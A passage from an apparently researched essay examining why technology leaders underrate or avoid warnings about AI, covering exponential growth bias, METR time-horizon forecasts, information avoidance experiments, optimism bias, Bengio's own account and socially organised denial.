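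Levy and Tasoff estimated α for a representative sample of Americans, who answered ten questions about the value of financial assets and earned money for accuracy. They worked online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Even so, about a third had an α of 0, the median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. People with a higher α had saved more than others with similar income and education, which suggests that the error matters outside experiments.

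Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people an index of pollution that multiplied by about 2.7 each year and asked them to predict its value for 1979, the tenth year in the series. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

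A follow-up experiment, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, found the result stated in its title. It also reports that people in the earlier work applied a steady growth factor but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. They would treat a quantity that multiplies by 2.7 each year as if it grew by about 22% or less. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study flawed, though the title indicates that its conclusion was right. Later experiments with other designs have found the same error.

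Stango and Zinman (2009) looked for effects of exponential growth bias in household finances. Using the American Survey of Consumer Finances for 1977 and 1983, they measured the bias by the size of people's errors on a question about loan interest. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, people who made larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, held less of their wealth in shares and had a lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different. These results are suggestive, but a single question is a crude test, especially when it requires several steps of arithmetic and nobody is paid to get it right.

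### Whether expertise and instruction help

Technology executives may judge exponential growth better than the average person because they are more numerate, but education alone doesn't seem to help much. Levy and Tasoff found no relation between α and education, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, cites studies that found the bias even among people with advanced training in mathematics. It adds that some heads of state played down COVID-19 or failed to respond in the early months, although they may have had reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

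The way growth is described affects how much people underestimate it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 Swiss university students in March 2020, when the news was full of exponential curves. Most studied subjects such as law, medicine or architecture, and the researchers excluded students of mathematics and science. The students read that a country had 974 cases of a disease and guessed, without a calculator, how many it would have in 30 days. One group read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and the other that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. The right answer was about a million. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second.

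In the first group, 83% of the students thought the other participants had guessed too low, as did 91% in the second, but most of them still guessed too low themselves. METR reports its trend in doubling times, which was the more helpful version for the students, but even with that version their median guess was only a quarter of the correct answer.

Plotting growth on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value instead of adding to it, can also help people predict it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from a series of graphs. They badly underestimated it on an ordinary scale and came close on a logarithmic one. But Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found in *Is my visualization better than yours?* that people make more mistakes when describing what a graph shows if its scale is logarithmic. A short mathematics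 lesson reduced the errors on both scales. People with a better mathematical education had done no better before the lesson but learned more from it.

Another way to reduce the error is to chart the inverse of a growing quantity. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people judged a shrinking quantity much better than a growing one, so a briefing on AI could chart the falling cost of a fixed result instead of the rising capability of the models. Real measurements of AI are also noisy, which probably makes the misjudgment worse. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

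Correcting the error can change what people want done. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants recalled the number of cases over the previous five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Correcting such mistakes raised support for distancing, though greater support does not necessarily mean that people then stayed at home.

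None of these experiments tested technology executives, who can use a spreadsheet or ask someone else to do the calculation. That helps only if they realise they need it. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered participants help with the arithmetic and found that the amount people would pay for it was almost unrelated to how much it helped them.

### How people judge progress in AI

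Nathan Meikle (2018) applied this research to AI in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, his doctoral dissertation in business administration at the University of Utah. He expected people to underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias and to reject its unpleasant implications because of motivated reasoning. He ran six studies of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the table, agreement is rated from 1 to 7, and d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

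| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 213 | Guess when computers would manage 12 tasks, including four they had already managed | Median guesses for those four were 3 to 14 years too late |
| 388 | Give a year by which AI would have even odds of matching people in most professions, or of passing for human in an hour's typed conversation | Medians of 2040 and 2030; experts had said 2045 and 2040 |
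| 455 | Guess what $1 would become at one of six growth rates | At 10% a year for 20 years, 61% guessed too low; at 100%, 92% did |
| 802 | Choose how computers compare with people (or chimpanzees) and how fast they improve, then rate what this implies in 50 years | Agreement of 4.29 for people and 4.54 for chimpanzees, a difference that explained about 1% of the variation |
| 639 | Rate forecasts about AI with a good consequence, a bad one or none | Agreement of 4.15, 3.66 and 4.16; d = 0.39 between bad and none |
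| 909 | Rate forecasts that computers would help with, or replace people in, essentially all jobs, at three growth rates | Agreement of 4.09 for helping and 3.48 for replacing (d = 0.34); 3.99 for the slowest growth and 3.63 for the fastest (d = 0.20) |

The first study is the best-known kind of evidence that the public's knowledge of AI is out of date. In September 2017, the median participant thought that a computer would beat a professional poker player in 2020, although one had done so that January. But missing that news is different from misjudging how fast capabilities grow. Some of the tasks were also loosely worded. A participant who took "correctly identify types of cancer" to mean reliable diagnosis in ordinary hospitals could reasonably have answered 2030, regardless of what a computer had done in a 2016 demonstration.

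The second study went against Meikle's prediction, as he acknowledges. If laypeople underestimate exponential progress and experts don't, laypeople should expect powerful AI later than experts do, but they expected it sooner. The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the public in 2017. Meikle also points out that the experts may be the ones who were wrong.

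The third study convincingly reproduces the bias, but it concerns money in a bank rather than AI. The fifth and sixth studies concern AI, and participants were less willing to accept the bad outcomes, as Meikle predicted. The differences are modest, and some of them can be explained without bias. The unpleasant version of the forecast added mass unemployment, and a participant can believe that robots will do most human tasks by 2060 but doubt that this will cause mass unemployment. In the sixth study, the slow-growth forecast was for the year 4516 and the fast-growth one for 2055. Finding the slow-growth forecast more believable is not good evidence of bias, because it gives computers another 2,461 years. Meikle also expected the two biases to make each other worse, but found no evidence that they did.

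Meikle and Bonner later published a version of this work, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, in a psychology journal. In the University of Kansas announcement, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle illustrated the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times, which he said comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. The error, whoever made it, illustrates that people can know about the bias and still underestimate exponential growth.

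### A forecast from two measurements

METR's time horizons show how much a forecast over a few months depends on whether it assumes straight-line growth or repeated doubling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August. Suppose an executive had only these two numbers and wanted to predict the horizon of a leading model on 5 February 2026.

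The horizon had risen by 154 minutes in 164 days, or a little under a minute a day. At that rate, it would reach about 6.4 hours after another 182 days. An executive who thought in percentages would notice that it had multiplied by 3.6, doubling about every 89 days. If that continued, it would double slightly more than twice in the next 182 days and reach about 14.6 hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on that date, and METR's figure for it was 11 hours 59 minutes. The doubling forecast was about 22% too high, and the straight-line forecast 46% too low.

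The comparison is rough because METR published the two earlier figures before a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and the Opus 4.6 figure after it. If the correction took the full 20% off GPT-5's horizon and nothing off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the straight line would give 4.9 hours and constant doubling 9.1. Both forecasts would be too low, but the straight line would still be much further off. Two models are also too few for a reliable forecast, and a different pair would give a different doubling time.

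The gap between the forecasts widens quickly. By May 2026, the straight-line forecast is about 8 hours and the doubling forecast is about 30. That month, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker with a horizon of at least 16 hours, twice the straight-line figure. The result can't confirm the doubling forecast, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

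### Statistics that move late

The executives in Suleyman's boardroom asked why economic indicators showed no sign of what he predicted, but such indicators tend to lag behind capability. Suppose a firm's projects each take its staff 80 hours, and it will use AI only when AI can finish a whole project at least half the time. If AI can finish one-hour tasks that reliably today, and the length of task it can manage doubles every seven months, the rate METR first measured, it will reach 64-hour tasks in three and a half years. Capability will have grown 64-fold, but the firm will still employ everyone it did before and will have had no effect on the employment figures. It will start using AI only during the next doubling, when the task length reaches 80 hours.

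Real firms can hand over parts of a project, which would make the change more gradual. But they also need time to buy a system, test it and reorganise the work, and statisticians need more time to collect the results. Meikle adds that some technologies need new laws or infrastructure before anyone can adopt them.

Early progress on the Human Genome Project was a misleading indicator of how long the work would take. According to Meikle, scientists planned in 1990 to sequence the human genome in 15 years, although they had sequenced only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. Anyone who extrapolated from that rate would have predicted that the work would take thousands of years. The scientists finished in 13 because computing sped up exponentially, as they had expected.

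The boardroom's question is still a reasonable one. Employment statistics would also stay flat if AI were never going to replace many workers, so flat statistics are weak evidence either way. (The section "When doubting a warning is reasonable, and what persuades" covers what the employment data now show.) The person giving the warning ought to be able to say which number should move first and roughly when. In the imaginary firm, that number would be the length of the tasks staff hand over to AI. If it didn't grow either, the executives would have good reason to doubt the forecast.

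### Whether misjudged growth explains non-response

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from specialists and people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, an opinion essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, attributes such repeated underestimates to "exponential blindness".

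That diagnosis may be right, but a forecast that turns out too low doesn't show why it was low. An expert might have understood where the trend led but expected it to slow down. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking experts first what the trend implies if it continues, and then whether they expect it to continue. Only a wrong answer to the first question is exponential growth bias.

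Meikle's fourth study comes close to this. Participants chose their own starting point and growth rate, and Meikle did the arithmetic, so they couldn't get it wrong. For example, participants who said that people are 1,000 times as intelligent as computers and that computers improve by 50% a year were told that computers would be about 600,000 times as intelligent as people in 50 years. Average agreement with these projections was only slightly above the middle of the scale. Meikle attributes the gap between the human and chimpanzee versions to motivated reasoning (see "Avoiding unwelcome information"). But the chimpanzee version didn't convince participants either, and they may simply have doubted that anything improves by 50% a year for half a century.

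They would have had a point, because many things that grow exponentially at first later level off as they approach a limit. The early part of such a curve can look exactly like growth with no limit. Bartlett's bacteria, for example, stop doubling at noon because the bottle is full. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that computer hardware will level off too, citing slower recent trends and the technology's physical limits, though it acknowledges that another kind of hardware could take over. Someone who expects a limit still needs some idea of where it is, because something that levels off after five more doublings will have grown 32-fold by then.

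People also confuse two claims about growth. The first is that a quantity doubles every seven months, which means it grows at a constant percentage rate. The second is the "singularity hypothesis", which, as the philosopher Thorstad describes it, predicts the intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel doubted, in which the growth rate keeps rising. A leader can reject the second claim and still accept everything METR has measured.

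Experts also sometimes expect progress to come sooner than it does. At a conference, Meikle asked Stuart Russell when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. Meikle also asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, and their median answer was 2055. He presented this as a sign that the public would be surprised by how soon the cars arrived. People were still doing most of the driving at the end of 2025, and the public's guess now looks less naive.

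Self-driving cars were easy to misjudge partly because they had impressed people in demonstrations for years. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people mistake AI's rare best performances for its normal reliability. Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. A system with a 12-hour time horizon still fails at half of the tasks of that length. For a hospital that needs an error rate of one in a thousand, several doublings of that horizon may make little difference, so its managers could follow the trend precisely and still be right to change nothing yet.

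The biggest difficulty for this explanation is that the technology industry has planned around exponential growth for decades. Gordon Moore, who noticed in 1965 that computing capability kept doubling, later became chairman of Intel, and few industries have had more practice at acting on such a trend. Executives who order data centres for demand that doesn't exist yet are presumably projecting a growth trend forward. Exponential growth bias also can't explain why Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to go on getting smarter and shared Bill Joy's concerns, rejected broad relinquishment and accepted only narrow limits, such as not developing nanotechnology that can replicate itself in the natural environment.

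Misjudging the pace of AI is a better explanation for inaction by people further from the technology, such as a director who sees the figures once a quarter or a manager who decides in January what the company will need in December. People who build AI can usually see how fast capabilities are growing, and some of them may expect to come through whatever happens. The Foundation for American Innovation essay describes people in general who think this way as "tsunami optimists", who ignore the official forecasts and believe they can ride out the wave from their high-rise.

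## Avoiding unwelcome information

A leader can understand how fast AI is improving and still prefer not to think about it. This is part of what Mustafa Suleyman calls pessimism aversion, but he doesn't suggest how to measure it. Economists and psychologists have measured some narrower habits that it might consist of. An executive may never open a safety report, may read it but give the worrying parts too little weight, or may believe all of it and then put it out of his mind. Researchers have much better evidence that people avoid unwelcome information than that they underweight it or put it out of mind.

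### Not looking

People often miss useful information because they are busy. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, therefore count people as avoiding information only if they know it is available and either have free access to it or would turn it down even if it were free. A chief executive who skips a 200-page evaluation because of a full diary doesn't meet this definition, but might if they also decline a colleague's offer to summarise it over lunch.

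Economists traditionally assumed that people wouldn't avoid free information, because it can improve a decision and anyone who finds it useless can ignore it. They allowed for strategic exceptions, such as a union leader who doesn't ask members whether they would accept an offer so that he can bargain harder. Golman and colleagues argue that people also care directly about what they believe, so bad news can make them worse off even when it is free.

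Researchers can rule out expense or effort as the reason people avoid information by paying them to look at it. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that the review describes, participants could learn whether they had either of two herpes viruses. To avoid finding out, 5% gave up $10 for the first virus and 16% did so for the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants considered more serious. Fear isn't always the main reason, though. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result, but only 23% of those who didn't go back said they were afraid of it.

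Investors face a similar choice when they hear that the stock market has fallen. An investor's own shares have probably fallen too, but she won't know by how much unless she logs in to her account. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) reasoned in *The ostrich effect* that she may put off looking if knowing about a loss feels worse than suspecting it, but that she has good reason to look after a rise.

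Karlsson and colleagues tested this with daily records from two large groups. Between January 2002 and October 2004, people logged in to the Swedish state pension system about 10,900 times a day. The researchers subtracted the changes people made to their investments, to count only the visits made to look, and compared that count with how far the stock market had moved from its average over the previous four days. A rise of one percentage point was associated with 120 to 140 more visits a day, or a little over 1%. At the American investment company Vanguard, which had about 417,000 logins a day between January 2006 and June 2008, the same rise was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 more, or roughly 5%.

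The American result is clear, and the Swedish one is smaller and less certain. The Swedish records do suggest that people don't log in more in rising markets just because they are thinking of trading. Visits followed the market closely even after the researchers controlled for trades, but trades hardly followed it once they controlled for visits.

Some of the effect may come from enjoying good news rather than avoiding bad news. In a follow-up study, investors were more likely to log in several times over a weekend when the market was up, although it was closed and the figures couldn't have changed. According to Columbia Business School, the same study found that men, older investors and wealthier investors were more likely to behave like ostriches. Many chief executives fit that description, although checking a pension account is very different from reading a safety report. These investors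 also traded less after the market fell, which may have kept them from selling in a panic.

### Not asking what a choice does to others

An investor who doesn't look mainly harms herself, whereas warnings about AI are largely about harm to other people. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) devised an experiment closer to the AI case. Participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, taking the $6 leaves a stranger with $1, and taking the $5 gives the stranger $5. The other version swaps the stranger's payoffs, so taking the $6 is also better for the stranger. Participants don't know which version they are playing, but they can find out for free by clicking a button.

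Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that some participants in the original experiment had skipped the click that revealed the stranger's payoffs out of laziness, or because doing nothing seems more innocent than doing harm. In their replication, everyone had to open one of two folders, only one of which showed those payoffs. The experimenters couldn't tell which folder each participant had opened.

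| | Dana, Weber and Kuang | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose not to find out | 44% | 53% |
| Gave up $1 to help the stranger, with payoffs shown | 74% | 78% |
| Gave up $1 to help the stranger, with payoffs hidden until requested | 37% | 22% |

The replication had just 54 students, half of whom only received money, but its results were similar. None of the students who stayed ignorant gave up the dollar. Many people will apparently make a small sacrifice for a stranger if they know it will help, but would rather not find out whether it will. Dana and colleagues called the excuse that ignorance provides "moral wiggle room".

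*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined the results of many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid this information than when the experimenters supplied it.

The results behind these averages vary widely. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) reviewed 14 studies that used Dana and colleagues' game and found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant. More people did so when they were short of time. In one experiment, far fewer did so when participants saw the payoffs unless they asked not to, so a company might get more executives to look at worrying test results by sending them automatically. Studies with Norwegian participants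 found no effect. Grossman and Hua also think that inattention or short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance, so some of the 40% may not have been looking for an excuse.

### When it pays not to know

A simple model shows when a technology leader might prefer ignorance. Suppose he suspects that a system his company is building could do serious damage, and he could find out for certain with a free test. If the danger is real and he does nothing, he will suffer a loss H, which includes money, reputation and his concern for the people harmed. Acting would prevent a fraction e of that loss but would bring a loss C of its own. Bad news would also add a loss D from distress and a loss L from new obligations, such as having to tell regulators or pay damages that he could otherwise have escaped.

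Suppose, too, that without the test he would carry on as before. Then the test is useful only if it brings bad news and he acts on it, so he takes it if

eH − C > D + L

If eH is less than C, he wouldn't act even if he knew, so the left side counts as zero. The table uses H = 100, C = 20 and D = 10.

| Situation | e | L | Gain from acting | Cost of knowing | Takes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
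| He can prevent most of the damage | 0.6 | 5 | 40 | 15 | Yes |
| He can prevent some of it | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| He can prevent very little | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 15 | No |
| He can prevent most of it, but knowing makes him liable | 0.6 | 35 | 40 | 45 | No |

A leader who can prevent some of the damage would act if told the result, but would rather not ask. Woolley and Risen found something similar when they offered people an imaginary slice of cake. About 63% said they didn't want to know how many calories it contained. The researchers then showed everyone a calorie count, and a high one made people less likely to order the cake, whether or not they had wanted to see it. A warning may therefore still influence someone who has tried to avoid it.

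When the leader can prevent very little, the information is of little use to him, and even slight distress is enough to make him avoid it. An executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may be in this position. (The section "Why leaders who accept a warning may still not act" covers whether such executives are right.) Medical studies support this part of the model. Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people whether they would take a test for a genetic condition, and 33% to 47% said they would if there was no treatment, compared with 80% to 93% if there was one. Someone who wants a leader to look at bad news should probably also bring a plan for responding to it.

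Liability can make even a powerful leader prefer not to know. Golman and colleagues note that the law often punishes negligence only if the person knew of a danger or could reasonably be expected to know of it. A court that considered only what the leader knew would reward him for not looking. If it also considered what he ought to have known, he would owe the 35 whether or not he took the test. The distress would then be his only reason to avoid the test, and it would not be enough to stop him from taking it.

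H covers only the leader's own losses. If the public stands to lose ten times as much, the sum does not change unless he cares about the public or expects to pay for the damage. Van der Weele's follow-up to the $6 experiment suggests that people do behave this way. Participants looked more often when the generous choice cost them less, but not when the selfish choice did more harm to the stranger.

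The model so far leaves out the relief good news would bring. Suppose relief is worth 2 to the leader who can prevent some of the damage. Bad news would leave him 5 worse off than not knowing, so he should take the test only if he puts the chance of danger below two in seven, or about 29%. A leader who thinks the warning is nonsense should be happy to take the test, because he expects it to prove him right. If he avoids it anyway, he may be less confident than he sounds. Patients seem to behave this way too. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing.

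### Discounting bad news

People who do look may still treat good and bad news differently. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan published the best-known experiment on this in 2011. Participants estimated their chances of misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery. The researchers then told them the average risk for people like them and asked them to estimate again. Participants changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first guess than when it was higher. The researchers concluded that people remain optimistic by learning less from bad news.

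Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this pattern could be a statistical artifact. Suppose a non-smoker puts her own risk of lung cancer at 2% and the average at 10%, then learns that the average is 6%. Sharot's original method would count this as bad news, because 6% is higher than 2%. But the average is lower than she thought, so if anything she should reduce her own estimate. If she did, the researchers would record her as ignoring bad news even though she had reasoned correctly.

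Asking participants to estimate the average risk as well as their own solves this problem. Shah and colleagues argued that other problems remained, and their five experiments showed no evidence of optimistic updating. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias still appeared in three further tests. In 2022, Burton, Shah and others reported the same lopsided pattern for neutral events, which involve no good or bad news. The two sides have not settled the dispute. The result for neutral events is hard to reconcile with Sharot's interpretation, but it doesn't show that people treat good and bad news equally.

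Experiments that use other methods do suggest a bias. Eil and Rao gave people early hints about how they had done on an intelligence test or how attractive others found them, and paid them for accurate predictions of the final result. People with good hints raised their predictions, but people with bad hints did not lower theirs as much. Mobius and colleagues compared people's revisions of beliefs about their own ability with the statistically correct ones. People revised too little after both good and bad news, but less after bad news. Both experiments tested beliefs about the participants themselves, however, and an executive who is biased about his own intelligence may not be biased about AI.

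Having a side to defend can also affect how people read evidence. Babcock and colleagues gave people a legal case file before or after telling them which side they would represent, and paid them for correctly predicting the judge's ruling. People who knew their side before reading the file made much more biased predictions and were less likely to settle. A technology executive who first reads about the dangers of AI after joining an AI company is in much the same position.

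### Believing without dwelling on it

It is harder to measure whether people avoid thinking about something they believe. One method is to offer them a distraction. Falk and Zimmermann told participants that they might receive electric shocks, and found that they were more inclined to avoid learning whether the shocks were coming if they could play a quiz game while they waited. Running a fast-growing company may be at least as absorbing, which could make it easier for technology leaders to avoid thinking about warnings they believe.

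Another method is to compare what people know with how they live. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited illness, and many people know from their family history that they may develop it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that people at risk who hadn't taken the genetic test made the same kinds of life decisions as people who had tested negative, while people who had tested positive chose very differently. But the untested people tended to be optimistic about their chances, so they may have underestimated the risk rather than recognized it and avoided thinking about it.

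Yampolskiy describes a similar gap among people who work on AI. He says denial of AI risk is often implicit, because individuals or research groups accept the science but don't come to terms with it or act on it. Suleyman might be an example, since the talk at the seminar on engineered diseases shook him but he stayed silent.

Not dwelling on a danger is often sensible. A surgeon probably operates better if she isn't thinking about death rates. Whether a leader's plans allow for the danger matters more than how often he thinks about it.

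Avoiding bad news may not make people feel better. Smith and colleagues followed patients for six months after bowel operations that left them with an opening in the abdomen for waste. Patients whose operations were permanent grew happier, and ended up about as happy as the general population. Patients who might later have the operation reversed began slightly happier than the first group but grew steadily less happy. These patients hadn't chosen their uncertainty, but the study suggests that a leader could expect the truth to hurt more than it would, without realizing how unpleasant it is to keep wondering.

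### What AI researchers have said about themselves

Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading AI researchers of the past three decades, has given some of the most direct testimony. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he describes a psychological challenge he had been facing and asks why top AI researchers disagree so strongly about the largest risks when they are generally rational people with similar values.

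Bengio writes that for most of his career he didn't think about the harm his work could do, because the results seemed far from human abilities and the work was only academic. He now believes that he was "wrong and short-sighted" and that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI systems that surpass humans.

He began to change his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to TIME, he had a "visceral" reaction to it and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally, to how quickly AI could surpass people. He told the magazine that it was very challenging to realise that work he had expected to be great for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". He compared it to believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

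This is good evidence that accepting a warning can hurt, particularly when it concerns one's life's work, but weaker evidence that fear of being hurt had kept him from looking. By his own account, he ignored the dangers because they seemed remote, and someone who sincerely thinks a danger is remote has little reason to investigate it. His distress came once he took the dangers seriously. He may also have had motives he didn't notice at the time, but his essay can't establish that.

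In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". If so, his worry went against his wishes and is hard to explain as motivated reasoning. He could still be wrong, and he has since become well known for his warnings, which gives him a different stake in the argument.

In a passage of *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) that Yampolskiy quotes, Seth Baum argues that AI capable of outperforming people could damage their sense of self-worth, because they may find it hard to feel good and effective if computers are about to supersede them. He thinks at least some people could reject information about superintelligence for this reason, even if it is true. Alan Turing similarly wrote in 1950 that the belief in human superiority was likely to be strong in intellectual people, because they value thinking more highly than others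 do.

Baum also says that people become more receptive to threatening information once something has strengthened their sense of self-worth. A researcher could test this by asking half of a group of engineers to write about something they are proud of, then giving the whole group the same warning about superintelligence. If Baum is right, the engineers who did the writing should find the warning more convincing than the others do. Both halves should respond alike to a warning about earthquakes, a danger that doesn't threaten their self-worth.

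His argument may apply better to a mathematician than to the head of an AI company, who could feel more important for having built the machine that supersedes everyone else. Bengio's distress was different too. He was upset that his work might be harmful, and doesn't seem to have been mainly bothered by being less clever than a computer.

### Whether this describes technology leaders

Few participants in these studies ran an organization. They were mostly students, patients, ordinary investors and people recruited online. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, however, tested managers from German firms. Each manager read equal numbers of arguments for and against moving an imaginary company and decided what it should do. The managers then formed groups of five, which could ask for up to five more arguments on each side. Every group chose more arguments that supported its majority's view than arguments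 that opposed it, and the imbalance was greatest when all five managers already agreed. (The section "How groups and companies filter out bad news" covers how avoidance spreads between colleagues.) The experiment shows that managers can select information badly, but the information wasn't frightening and reading it carried no legal risk.

The heads of the leading AI companies appear to have considered the risks. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence, what he thought motivated them. Bourgon said he tries hard not to pretend he knows what is going on inside people's heads, but noted that many of them had written about the subject long before they were billionaires. They resemble the people in Babcock's experiment who read the file before learning which side they were on.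 Their wealth can't have caused those early conclusions, though it may discourage them from reconsidering.

People can also have motives for alarm. Golman and colleagues point out that people protect beliefs in which they have invested time, money or effort. Someone who has built a career on warning about AI has made that kind of investment, and may also owe their status and most of their friends to it. Even without a career at stake, people sometimes prefer bad news that agrees with what they believe. Sunstein and colleagues asked people how much the United States would warm by 2100, before and after showing them a new estimate. People with weak beliefs in climate change revised their answers only if the new estimate was better, which pessimism aversion could explain. It could not explain why people with strong beliefs revised theirs more if the estimate was worse.

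Superintelligence may also attract attention because it makes a good story. *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats* applies the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to events as well as people, with Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, as its main example. A person captivated by such a threat might pay it more attention than the evidence justifies. If she never reads studies that might reassure her, she is avoiding information as much as an executive who ignores a safety report.

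To show that a particular leader is avoiding information, a critic would need evidence that he knew it existed, could easily have obtained it and chose not to. A pattern over time would be more convincing than a single refusal. If he reads test results promptly when the early signs are good but leaves them unopened when the signs are bad, he is behaving like the investors. Asking for good results in writing and bad ones in conversation would also be suspicious, although he might be following legal advice. A leader who has read the worst results, can describe them accurately and still disagrees with the warnings is not avoiding information.

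An organisation's spending can provide evidence that it is avoiding unwelcome information. Golman and colleagues cite Rayner's account of a programme to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay in the United States. The programme judged its success by a computer model in which the water kept getting cleaner. Samples of the real water showed no discernible change, but the programme spent little on the field measurements that could have confirmed it wasn't working. A frontier developer would provide similar evidence if it spent generously on the safety tests it expected to pass and almost nothing on the others.

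## How groups and companies filter out bad news

People can avoid bad news much more easily when their colleagues don't want to talk about it either, because then nobody is likely to bring it up. Leaders also depend on other people for most of their bad news, and those people may soften it, withhold it or decide that reporting it is someone else's job.

### Silence among equals

In June 2000, the sociologist Kari Norgaard began a year of fieldwork in a rural community in western Norway that she calls Bygdaby. That winter, snow came about two months late, and the local ski area opened in late December with only artificial snow, which had never happened before. Norgaard's *Living in Denial* (2011) describes how little the residents responded. They didn't write letters to the editor, put pressure on politicians or burn less fossil fuel.

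*We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006), Norgaard's earlier paper on the same fieldwork, reports that residents understood the causes of global warming and accepted what scientists told them, so she rejects ignorance as an explanation. She met one person who said he wasn't concerned and a couple who raised doubts, but nobody who dismissed the issue as insignificant. Yet it never came up at the strategy meetings she attended, even those of environmental groups. People did mention climate change when they chatted about the strange weather, but it seems to have been out of place on a meeting agenda.

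Some residents noticed the split in themselves. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from the book, a teacher says, "We live in one way, and we think in another," and calls this a skill. Norgaard draws on the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argues that people learn from those around them what to notice and what to overlook, much as they learn manners. Norgaard calls the result socially organised denial. In Stanley Cohen's terms, it is implicatory denial, because the residents accepted the facts but carried on as before. Nobody had to forbid the subject. The dinner after Mustafa Suleyman's seminar, where everyone chatted as usual, may have been a small example.

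Norgaard also thinks the silence was convenient, because Norway owes much of its prosperity to oil. The share of Norwegians who told pollsters they were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40% in 1989 to less than 10% in 2001, while oil production expanded. The timing fits her explanation but doesn't show that oil money caused the decline.

The silence in the meetings could also be explained more innocently. A village committee can't do much about the climate, and its members may leave it off the agenda for the same reason they leave off nuclear proliferation. A high school student told Norgaard that many people think "I can't do anything about it anyway", which may be a rationalisation but is also roughly true. Norgaard's case would be stronger if she had counted how often the same groups discussed other problems they couldn't solve. The silence may also have been less complete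 than it sounds. Her paper says the local newspaper didn't discuss global warming, but the publisher's summary of her book says local and national papers linked the warm winter to it.

Engineers at a frontier developer have less excuse than the villagers, because they work on the technology that worries them. But each is one of thousands, and if an engineer raises the subject at every meeting, her colleagues will probably stop inviting her.

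### When one person's denial encourages another's

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis offered one explanation for why some groups settle into silence and others don't. He used the word "groupthink" for what he saw in disastrous decisions such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Later researchers criticised his account of those episodes. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou showed mathematically how sensible people could end up deluding one another.

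In his model, several people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it, which is good with probability q and otherwise bad. Because everyone sees the same news, nobody has a reason to copy a colleague who might know more. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it or manages to ignore it, perhaps by explaining it away. Each person then decides whether to put more work into the project, at a personal cost of c. Those who accepted the bad news stop, and those who ignored it carry on.

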